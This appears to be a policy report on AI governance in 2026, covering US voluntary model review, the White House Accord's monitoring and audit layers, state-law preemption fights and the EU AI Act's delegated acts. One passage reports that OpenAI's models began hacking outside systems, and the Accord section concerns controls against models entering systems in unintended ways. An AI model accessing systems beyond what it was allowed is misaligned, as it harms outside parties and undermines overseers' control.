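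Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese models that worry Washington most, though Chinese developers would have had little reason to volunteer. Some American developers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that look government-approved. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, urged Trump to release the framework's text.

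### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had cooperated with a government request before any framework existed. In late June, two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity policy and the other of science policy, asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

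On 26 June OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies (Axios, *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, 2026). To select them, OpenAI gave the government names and the government responded with feedback (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). OpenAI said it did not want this to become the "long-term default", but saw it as the best route to a wider release within weeks.

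The Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official rejected that description in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026): "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

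### The White House Accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which consists of a page of text and a page of signatures. Trump called it "morally binding". The same day, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), he signed an order directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The order placed no requirements on AI companies.

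Trump spoke of a large group of signatories, but the document carries six signatures besides his own, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) lists:

- Anthropic: Dario Amodei
- Google: Sundar Pichai
- Meta: Mark Zuckerberg
- Nvidia: Jensen Huang
- OpenAI: Greg Brockman, its president
- xAI: Elon Musk

A White House statement in December names the same six companies, but with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it now owns. Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that Microsoft and Amazon attended the September meeting but did not sign.

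The Accord has four layers of controls and audits. It originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the six companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, and agreed to the dates below. The dates come from the White House statement, as reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the company promised in September | What it added in December |
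|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
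| Outside auditor | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess the controls | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive the reports and see that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a committee meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make the Accord easier to check, because it will be clear on 1 January whether a company has an auditor. But the companies have set no date for finishing an audit, and each sets its own minimum standards. The published terms do not require a company to show the auditor's findings to the government or the public, or to delay a model that fails. The Associated Press reporters Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) noted in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised them before.

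### When a request becomes a threat

Jawboning is official pressure on a private party without formal legal process. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, and companies often agree because they are persuaded. The Supreme Court has set the constitutional limit in cases about speech.

In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but its notices thanked distributors in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards. One distributor stopped selling the listed books. The Supreme Court held that, despite the notices' polite wording, the commission was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship.

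The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to proceed. They asked whether a reasonable person could understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider the official's wording, tone, and authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences, but no single factor is decisive.

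OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take its best models offline. The public evidence on wording and tone favours the government. Both sides call it a request, and OpenAI distinguished its voluntary decision from Anthropic's situation. Nobody has reported that officials mentioned penalties, although the messages are not public.

The other two factors favour a finding of coercion. The two White House offices had no power of their own to block a release, but neither did the Rhode Island commission, which relied on prosecutors and the police. The Commerce Department belonged to the same administration and had just shown that it could stop a model with one letter. OpenAI's explanation also suggests it saw cooperation as necessary for a wider release. The company may have feared a similar letter, or it may have valued good relations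 with the officials writing the new framework.

After June, officials did mention consequences in public. Kessler told Congress in July that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid voluntary testing. That remark is much closer to the notices in *Bantam Books* than anything reported about the request to OpenAI, and a company that heard it could reasonably conclude that refusing the review would be risky. Roytburg and Nolan quote Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, who told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime".

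Even so, a company would probably struggle to win a case under *Vullo*. The test concerns threats meant to punish or suppress speech, and courts have not decided whether releasing an AI model is speech. The government would also argue that it was trying to keep a hacking tool from criminals, whereas the NRA alleged that Vullo objected to its advocacy. OpenAI's decision may therefore not have been fully voluntary, even if the government's pressure was constitutional.

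The Accord shows much weaker signs of coercion. Trump boasted that same month of his power over AI companies, but Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting and still declined to sign. The idea also came from a company. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) says it grew out of a conversation involving Zuckerberg, who began thinking about the pact at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg then reportedly drafted it. Companies had a good reason to offer such a pact, since promising to regulate themselves might prevent a stricter law.

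An agreement can also become harder to refuse over time. In *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models*, the law firm WilmerHale expects that the terms of the June order may appear in procurement standards and contracts. A company that sells to the government would then have to accept them or lose the business.

### The case for agreements

Supporters think voluntary agreements suit a technology that officials do not yet know how to regulate. In *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues, Kit Conklin considers voluntary review far better than broad licensing because it lets the government learn about dangerous models without slowing American companies in their competition with China. Tess deBlanc-Knowles adds that a common process saves each developer from inventing its own, as Anthropic had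 to do when it set up Project Glasswing.

Voluntary agreements are quick to make. The Accord went from a dinner conversation to signatures in about a week, whereas BIS spent most of a year preparing its reporting rule and never finished it. Agreements are also easy to revise, and the companies and the task force added five commitments with dates at a single meeting. If the minimum standards turn out badly, the companies can change them without waiting for an agency to publish a new rule. In exchange for this speed, officials have to accept whatever the companies are willing to sign, and they needed nine weeks to get even the first dates for commitments.

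The companies' technical knowledge is also an advantage, because they know which tests are informative and which controls engineers can build. But they also know which promises would require little of them. The events around the signing support both views of self-policing. The day before, OpenAI had halted the release of a new model over safety concerns. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside auditor reporting to independent directors could help with that problem, provided the directors act on what they hear.

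Amodei called the Accord only "a start". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that reducing AI's harms would take robust legal liability, regulation and a fundamental change in the race between developers. That race is the main reason to doubt that promises are enough. A developer that gives the government 30 days to examine a model may lose 30 days to a competitor, which can skip the review without breaking any rule.

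## Executive orders against state AI laws

Most binding rules written specifically for American AI developers come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, protects whistleblowers at the largest developers and requires those companies to publish their safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents to the state. A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to Addicting Info's explainer *Who gets to regulate AI?* New York and Illinois have also passed laws aimed at the largest developers.

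A president can use executive power against existing AI safeguards as well as to create new ones. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", which directed several federal agencies to act against state AI laws that the administration considered onerous.

### Why an order cannot cancel a state law

Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law prevail where the two conflict. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing in a statute that states may not regulate a subject. It can also do so by implication, as in conflict preemption, where courts apply the federal law if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. A federal agency's rule can also preempt state law,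 but only within the authority Congress gave the agency.

An executive order directs only the executive branch, so it cannot by itself void a state statute. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that state AI laws remain enforceable unless a court or Congress acts. Trump wrote in the order that his administration "must act with the Congress" to create a national standard.

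House Republicans had already tried to block state AI laws in 2025 by adding a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them to the budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it, after members of both parties and Republican governors objected over child safety and states' rights. In November Republicans were circulating new language to preempt enforcement of these laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trump signed the order three weeks later.

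The Senate vote did not make the order unlawful. Rejecting a moratorium is different from passing a law that protects state rules, and a state law that violates the Constitution is invalid however the Senate votes. But the vote left Trump without a statute that would displace state laws wholesale, so his agencies had to rely on the Constitution and older statutes to challenge them. Critics could also fairly complain that Trump was using lawsuits and grant money to pursue much the same goal as a measure that 99 senators had voted to remove.

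### Lawsuits and the Commerce Clause

*Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) gave the Attorney General 30 days to establish an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The order suggests suing on the grounds that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but it also allows any other ground the Attorney General finds.

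The first ground is a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against that commerce or burden it excessively, even where Congress has passed no law. A developer usually sells the same AI model in every state, so if California requires a safety measure, the developer will probably apply it nationwide. California's law would then affect the product sold to customers in Texas, who did not elect California's legislature.

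The strongest objection comes from *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all the affected farms were in other states. A state law is therefore not unconstitutional merely because it has effects outside the state. The Justice Department would have a better case against a law that favoured local companies, but a safety rule that applies equally to every large developer does not favour them.

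The second ground, preemption by existing regulations, has a simpler weakness. After Trump revoked President Biden's AI order, there were few federal AI rules for a state law to conflict with.

### The list of onerous laws

Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, naming the "onerous" ones and those it thought the task force should challenge. At a minimum, it had to name laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution.

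The list has no legal force of its own. It is meant to select targets for the task force and the funding restrictions. Calling a law "onerous" is a policy judgement, since a law can be expensive to obey and still be valid. The department can say that, in its opinion, a state's disclosure law violates the First Amendment, but only a court can strike the law down.

### Conditions on federal money

The Commerce Department also runs the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays states to extend high-speed internet. Trump told the department to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for the programme's "non-deployment funds", which are for purposes other than building networks. Other agencies had to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could qualify by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it while it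 received the money.

The legal theory is that the government may attach conditions to federal money because a state may refuse it. The main objection is that the power to spend belongs to Congress, so a department can add only the conditions that Congress allows, and Congress created BEAD to pay for broadband. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court also said that conditions on grants to states must be unambiguous and related to the purpose of the spending.

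Trump tried to supply that connection by telling the department to describe how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband projects and AI applications that need fast networks. The link is weak, because requiring AI developers to publish safety plans doesn't affect how well a fibre-optic cable works. The order also limits the exclusion to what federal law allows, which might leave the department with little power. Even so, the threat of losing funding could influence a state legislature before any court rules on the exclusion.

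### The two commissions

Trump also told the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Of the tasks given to agencies, only this one could replace state rules with a federal one. The obvious legal problem is that Congress gave the FCC power over communication by wire and radio, which may not cover the developers of AI models.

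The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, had to issue a policy statement explaining when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids deceptive business practices.
2. Users reasonably expect an AI model to pursue the goals they give it and to answer accurately.
3. A state law against algorithmic discrimination may lead a developer to change accurate answers so that results differ less between groups.
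4. A developer that does this without telling users deceives them, so federal law forbids what the state law requires.
5. Where the two conflict, federal law prevails.

The FTC (2026) used Colorado's AI law as its example and said that federal law implicitly preempts such laws where they conflict with it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a privacy group, counters that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a law that protects consumers, and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws.

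The word "undisclosed" weakens the argument further. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the proposal is aimed at companies that distort outputs towards "undisclosed objectives". A developer could therefore obey both laws by telling users about the adjustment. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, also objects to such disclaimers. EFF (2026) says the proposal violates the First Amendment by letting the commission judge which AI outputs are accurate enough. It also fears that the vague wording would help officials put improper informal pressure on developers.

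A policy statement is a weak instrument against state laws. It announces how an agency intends to enforce a statute, but a judge deciding whether that statute preempts a state law does not have to agree with the agency.

### Missed deadlines

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force on time, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026), but other agencies were late. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that by 24 April they had not completed or publicly announced any of the three steps due on 11 March. The FTC published its proposal on 1 July (Moriarty, *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, 2026).

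| Task | Deadline | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create the task force | 10 January 2026 | created on 9 January |
| Commerce Department: list onerous state laws | 11 March 2026 | no list by 24 April |
| Commerce Department: set broadband funding conditions | 11 March 2026 | no notice by 24 April |
| FTC: issue a policy statement | 11 March 2026 | proposal on 1 July, open for comment until 31 July |
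| FCC: open a proceeding on a disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | deadline not yet running on 24 April |
| White House advisers: recommend legislation | none | framework released in March 2026 |

The Commerce Department's delay held up other work. The FCC's deadline depended on the list, and Baker Botts cited the wait for the list as one reason the task force had not yet sued anyone.

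### Colorado replaces its law

Colorado's 2024 law was the only state AI law that Trump specifically criticised in the order. It required companies to prevent discrimination by AI systems used in decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April. This was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law.

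The Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in two ways. The law required companies to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups, which the department said would force them to discriminate, and it exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department did not argue preemption or rely on the Commerce Clause, although xAI's own claims included the Commerce Clause, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. The department could have made its argument without any executive order. It did not immediately respond when Axios asked whether the case was part of the work Trump had ordered (*Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law*, 2026).

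The law never took effect. xAI, the Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines while state legislators considered changes to the law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on 27 April a magistrate judge barred penalties until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. Because the state had joined the request, the pause is not evidence that either side was right.

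In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, which takes effect in January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when an automated system is used to make an important decision about them, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*, an analysis by the law firm McDermott, says the new law substantially reduces the burden on companies. The firm expects xAI and the Justice Department to challenge it too.

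Trump's order only partly explains why Colorado replaced its AI law. In August 2025, four months before the order, the state's legislators had voted to delay the original law to give themselves time to revise it. Governor Jared Polis supported the delay and set up a working group, which delivered a new draft in March 2026. But StateScoop reported in late April that nobody had yet introduced a bill based on the draft. Legislators then passed the replacement in less than two weeks. The lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that Colorado had already begun.

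### Minnesota keeps its law

Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into realistic sexual images. xAI sued in July 2026, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief that sets out the government's view in a case between other parties. The department argued that the Minnesota law went further than federal law but took no position on whether the judge should block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

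Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on 4 September. According to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026), he left the First Amendment question open and found that xAI had not shown the immediate, irreparable harm needed for a preliminary injunction. xAI had waited nearly three months after the law passed before suing. Frank also gave weight to Minnesota's having enacted it "democratically and nearly unanimously", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026).

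The government's brief seems inconsistent with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children. The order also protects child-safety laws less than that assurance suggests. It exempts them only from the federal statute that Trump's advisers were to propose, so the task force can still challenge them.

### States keep legislating

State legislators, including some Republicans, introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June. Illinois legislators almost unanimously passed a bill that requires developers to have an independent auditor check whether they follow their own safety policies. The report found no sign that the White House had withheld money from a state or gone to court against a state's AI law. By then the Justice Department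 had joined xAI's case in Colorado but had not filed its own.

The report also says that state legislators had moved from broad bills to narrower ones. The order may have contributed, but governors had already vetoed or otherwise blocked several broad bills because they thought the bills were too hard on the industry.

### One national market or no rule at all

Supporters of preemption want a single set of national rules. Trump's order warns of 50 different regulatory regimes, which it says are especially hard on start-ups. This worry is reasonable for laws on automated decisions, which can apply to any bank or employer that uses an AI system and can differ in their definitions and deadlines. It is much less convincing for laws on frontier models. California's law applies only to the largest developers, and a company with billions of dollars in revenue can manage three overlapping sets of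 safety reports, especially since Illinois based parts of its bill on the California and New York laws.

The states' main reply is that no federal rule would replace the state laws they lost. The executive branch can challenge a state law in court or threaten a state's funding, but neither step imposes a duty on AI companies. The federal review of new models is voluntary. In November 2026 the Justice Department formed a separate task force to coordinate its criminal and civil AI enforcement, as Dille (2026) reported in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, but the department has said it will not use prosecutions to create new AI rules. Many state officials would welcome national rules. In September, 26 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to set up a comprehensive framework immediately, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney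 General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans from unchecked AI* (2026).

Only Congress can fully satisfy both sides, and several proposals in 2026 aimed to combine preemption with new federal duties. In its own framework, released in March, the administration asked for a national standard that would override some state AI laws but leave states their powers over child protection, zoning, procurement and public services (Wilson Center, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*, 2026).

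In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and leading members of both parties attacked the proposal.

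In September, Senate negotiators went further with a draft that would override state AI laws while giving AI companies a duty of care and letting the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). This draft comes closest to meeting the states' objection because it would replace state duties with binding federal ones. Congress had enacted none of these proposals by late November.

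## Delegated and implementing acts under the EU AI Act

American officials have had to fit AI into statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes, but the European Union has a statute written for AI. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 after more than three years of negotiation. It puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and on the most capable general-purpose models.

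The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 national governments, pass EU laws. Both expected that parts of the AI Act would go out of date, so they let the European Commission change those parts without a new law.

### How the two kinds of act work

A delegated act can change the text of a law or add to it. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows this only for "non-essential elements", and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. An implementing act, under Article 291, sets uniform conditions for applying a law and cannot change its text. The Commission decides when to adopt either kind of act if the law sets no date, as LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains.

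The European Commission's *Article 97* gives the AI Act's procedure for delegated acts:

1. The Commission drafts the act and consults experts from each member state. It usually also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment.
2. It adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time.
3. Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one stops the act.
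4. If neither objects, the act enters into force. It can do so sooner if both tell the Commission early that they will not object.

For an implementing act, the Commission submits its draft to a committee of member-state representatives under Article 98. Approval requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. The same majority can also block the draft, though the Commission can then revise it or appeal to a higher committee. If neither side reaches that majority, the Commission can often adopt the draft. Parliament cannot veto it, but can object that it exceeds the Commission's powers. The Commission must then review the draft, but can keep it unchanged.

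Some EU laws let the Commission bring an urgent act into force immediately and hear objections afterwards. The AI Act has no such procedure for delegated or implementing acts.

### What the Commission can change

Premise 4 is that existing statutes already give the executive the power it needs. The Commission has a much firmer basis for this than Biden or Lutnick had, because the AI Act names each provision that the Commission can alter by delegated act.

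| Article | What the Commission can change |
|---|---|
| 6(6) and 6(7) | the conditions under which a system on the high-risk list escapes the high-risk rules |
| 7(1) and 7(3) | the list of high-risk uses, within the areas the Act already covers |
| 11(3) | the technical documentation for high-risk systems |
| 43(5), 43(6) and 47(5) | how companies show that high-risk systems comply |
| 51(3) | the computing threshold and benchmarks for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
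| 52(4) | the criteria for designating such a model individually |
| 53(5) and 53(6) | the documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep |
| 2(13), new in 2026 | which AI Act duties to limit where product-safety law protects people equally well |
| 30(2), new in 2026 | the categories used to describe what each certification body can assess |

These powers can be narrow. Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to the high-risk list only if it falls within an area already listed and poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. Hiring is a listed area, so the Commission could add a new kind of hiring software that met the risk test.

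The Commission holds each of these powers for five years at a time. The powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes renewal. Either body can revoke a power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid.

The original AI Act let the Commission use implementing acts to approve codes of practice, which help companies meet their duties. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, removed this power because the codes have limited legal effect. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and, for codes on general-purpose models, must publish the result. If it finds the code on labelling AI-generated content inadequate, it can still impose common rules by implementing act.

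### Raising the 10²⁵ threshold

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its systemic risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that its model is an exception.

Suppose the Commission decides in early January 2027 to raise the threshold to 10²⁶. The timetable below uses the drafting, comment and publication times from an implementing act the Commission adopted in July 2026.

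| Step | Time needed | Finished by |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the act and consult national experts | 3 months | early April 2027 |
| Take public comments | 4 weeks | early May 2027 |
| Revise and adopt the act | 3 months | early August 2027 |
| Wait for objections | 3 months, or 6 if extended | early November 2027, or early February 2028 |
| Publish the act and bring it into force | 3 to 4 weeks | about the end of November 2027, or of February 2028 |

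The change would therefore take about 11 months, or 14 with an extension, though early promises not to object could save two months or more. Until it took effect, a developer that had trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. Afterwards the presumption would no longer apply to that model, but the Commission could still designate it individually under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act*, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It could do the same for a small but dangerous model below the new threshold.

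The Commission has spent longer deciding whether to act than the whole procedure should take. In July 2025, France and Germany were already pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, and the Commission planned to brief governments that September. According to LexisNexis, an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026. But in April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to an update, and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). Nothing suggests that the Commission had adopted an update by early December.

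### Acts adopted by late 2026

The Commission does not appear to have adopted any delegated act under the AI Act by late 2026. It had adopted at least two implementing acts and was working on others.

| Implementing act | Main steps | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel of independent experts | adopted on 7 March 2025, seven months after the AI Act entered into force | in force |
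| Evaluating and fining developers of general-purpose models | in preparation by 2 December 2025, public draft on 12 March 2026, adopted on 20 July | in force since 10 August 2026 |
| Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | public draft on 2 December 2025, comments until 13 January 2026 | not adopted by 1 April 2026 |
| Investigating and fining companies over certain AI systems | public draft in autumn 2026 | draft in November 2026 |

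The first act, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), created the panel whose alerts can lead to a model's designation.

The second implementing act mattered more to AI companies. National officials were due to discuss it on 15 December 2025 (Bertuzzi 2025, *Enforcement of AI models' rules in preparation by EU Commission*). The public then had four weeks to comment on the draft (CMS 2026). The final rules entered into force on 10 August (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*), eight days after the Commission gained its power to fine these companies.

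The sandbox act moved more slowly. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented on the draft in March. In *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), the European Parliamentary Research Service warned that member states had little time left, because the AI Act's sandbox provisions were due to take effect in August and the Commission had not yet adopted the common rules. The Digital Omnibus then gave member states another year.

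### A power to block a model

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the act on general-purpose models, lets the European Commission demand access to a model's source code, weights and servers. It also lets the Commission make the developer switch off any logging that would track the Commission's tests. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must give the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

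Article 5(3) of the same act goes further by letting the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission can do this if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests that the AI Act protects. It needs only a prima facie finding, meaning that on first examination the developer seems to have broken the AI Act.

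This power is the nearest European counterpart to Lutnick's letter to Anthropic. The Commission exercises it through individual decisions, so it doesn't need a committee vote or a three-month wait each time. But the Commission must identify an apparent breach of the AI Act, whereas Lutnick gave Anthropic no explanation. The power also depends on AI rules that companies can read in advance.

### The Digital Omnibus

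The Commission could not use a delegated act to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules, because its power to amend the Act does not extend to Article 113, which sets the dates. Most of those rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but companies lacked the technical standards that would show them how to comply. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). They did not publish the first standard until October 2026.

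The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*), six days before the high-risk rules for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would have applied. It postponed those rules by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the high-risk rules for AI built into regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

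The European Commission's proposal would have let it decide on its own to start the high-risk rules earlier, once it judged that standards and other guidance were ready. Parliament and the Council also refused it this discretion, and the final law has fixed dates instead.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real, and that the delay only gave Brussels more time while leaving the excessive demands on high-risk systems in place. The delay did at least spare companies from having to comply before the standards existed.

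The Omnibus is evidence that executive action is not always much faster than legislation. It took 250 days from proposal to entry into force. The implementing act on general-purpose models took 151 days from its public draft, but the Commission had been preparing it for at least 100 days before that. This comparison somewhat overstates the speed of legislation, because the 250 days exclude the Commission's work on the Omnibus before proposing it, and the August deadline gave legislators an unusual reason to hurry. Still, Parliament and the Council can amend a technology law within a year when both want to.

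### What is "non-essential"?

The treaty does not define "essential element". The EU's Court of Justice has said that a provision is essential if adopting it requires political choices that belong to the legislature. In 2012 it annulled rules on sea-border patrols that the Council had adopted without full legislation. The rules let border guards stop ships and detain people, and the court held that only the legislature could grant powers that interfere so seriously with fundamental rights.

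The Commission cannot change some parts of the AI Act by itself. Only legislators can add to the list of banned AI practices, as they did in the Omnibus by prohibiting AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

The computing threshold is a harder case because it looks technical but also determines which companies carry the Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models. Legislators expressly let the Commission update it to reflect the state of the art, so a tenfold increase to match better hardware and training methods would probably be lawful. A threshold so high that almost no model reached it would undo a political choice by Parliament and the Council. The reason for a change matters too. Legislators did not grant the power to ease the burden on French and German companies, the aim that Bertuzzi reported.

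The new power in Article 2(13) is easier to challenge. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where companies can skip some AI Act duties, such as risk management and human oversight, because product law already protects people equally well. Legislators required that the overall level of protection not fall, which limits the Commission's choice. But it is partly a political judgement whether, for example, medical device rules protect a patient's rights as well as the AI Act does.

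The blocking power in Regulation 2026/1755 raises a related problem, because an implementing act cannot add new powers to a law. A developer could argue that the AI Act lets the Commission set only detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards, not create a new emergency measure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 of the Act already lets it ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and that the regulation only sets out how to do so urgently. That reply is reasonable, but blocking a product before formal proceedings begin is hard to describe as a procedural step.

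### Is Parliament's veto a real check?

Parliament has more formal control over delegated acts than Congress has over American export rules, which congressional committees cannot veto, but that control is difficult to use. An objection needs a majority of all members, now 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the objection. Parliament must also accept or reject an act as a whole. It could not, for example, keep a new benchmark for AI models while removing an accompanying threshold it thought too high.

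In July 2022, some members of the European Parliament tried to block a delegated act that classed certain gas and nuclear investments as sustainable. They won 278 votes, 75 short of the 353 needed. They would also have lost under an ordinary majority, since 328 members voted against them.

The veto does have some effect, however. In 2019 the Council blocked a delegated act on how vehicles communicate with each other, after governments complained that it favoured wifi over mobile networks. The Commission also has reason to avoid a defeat, so it may change a draft before a vote. Parliament's experts can attend the meetings where national experts discuss the draft, and they receive the documents at the same time as the national experts. This informal influence probably matters more than the vote itself, but outsiders can rarely measure it.

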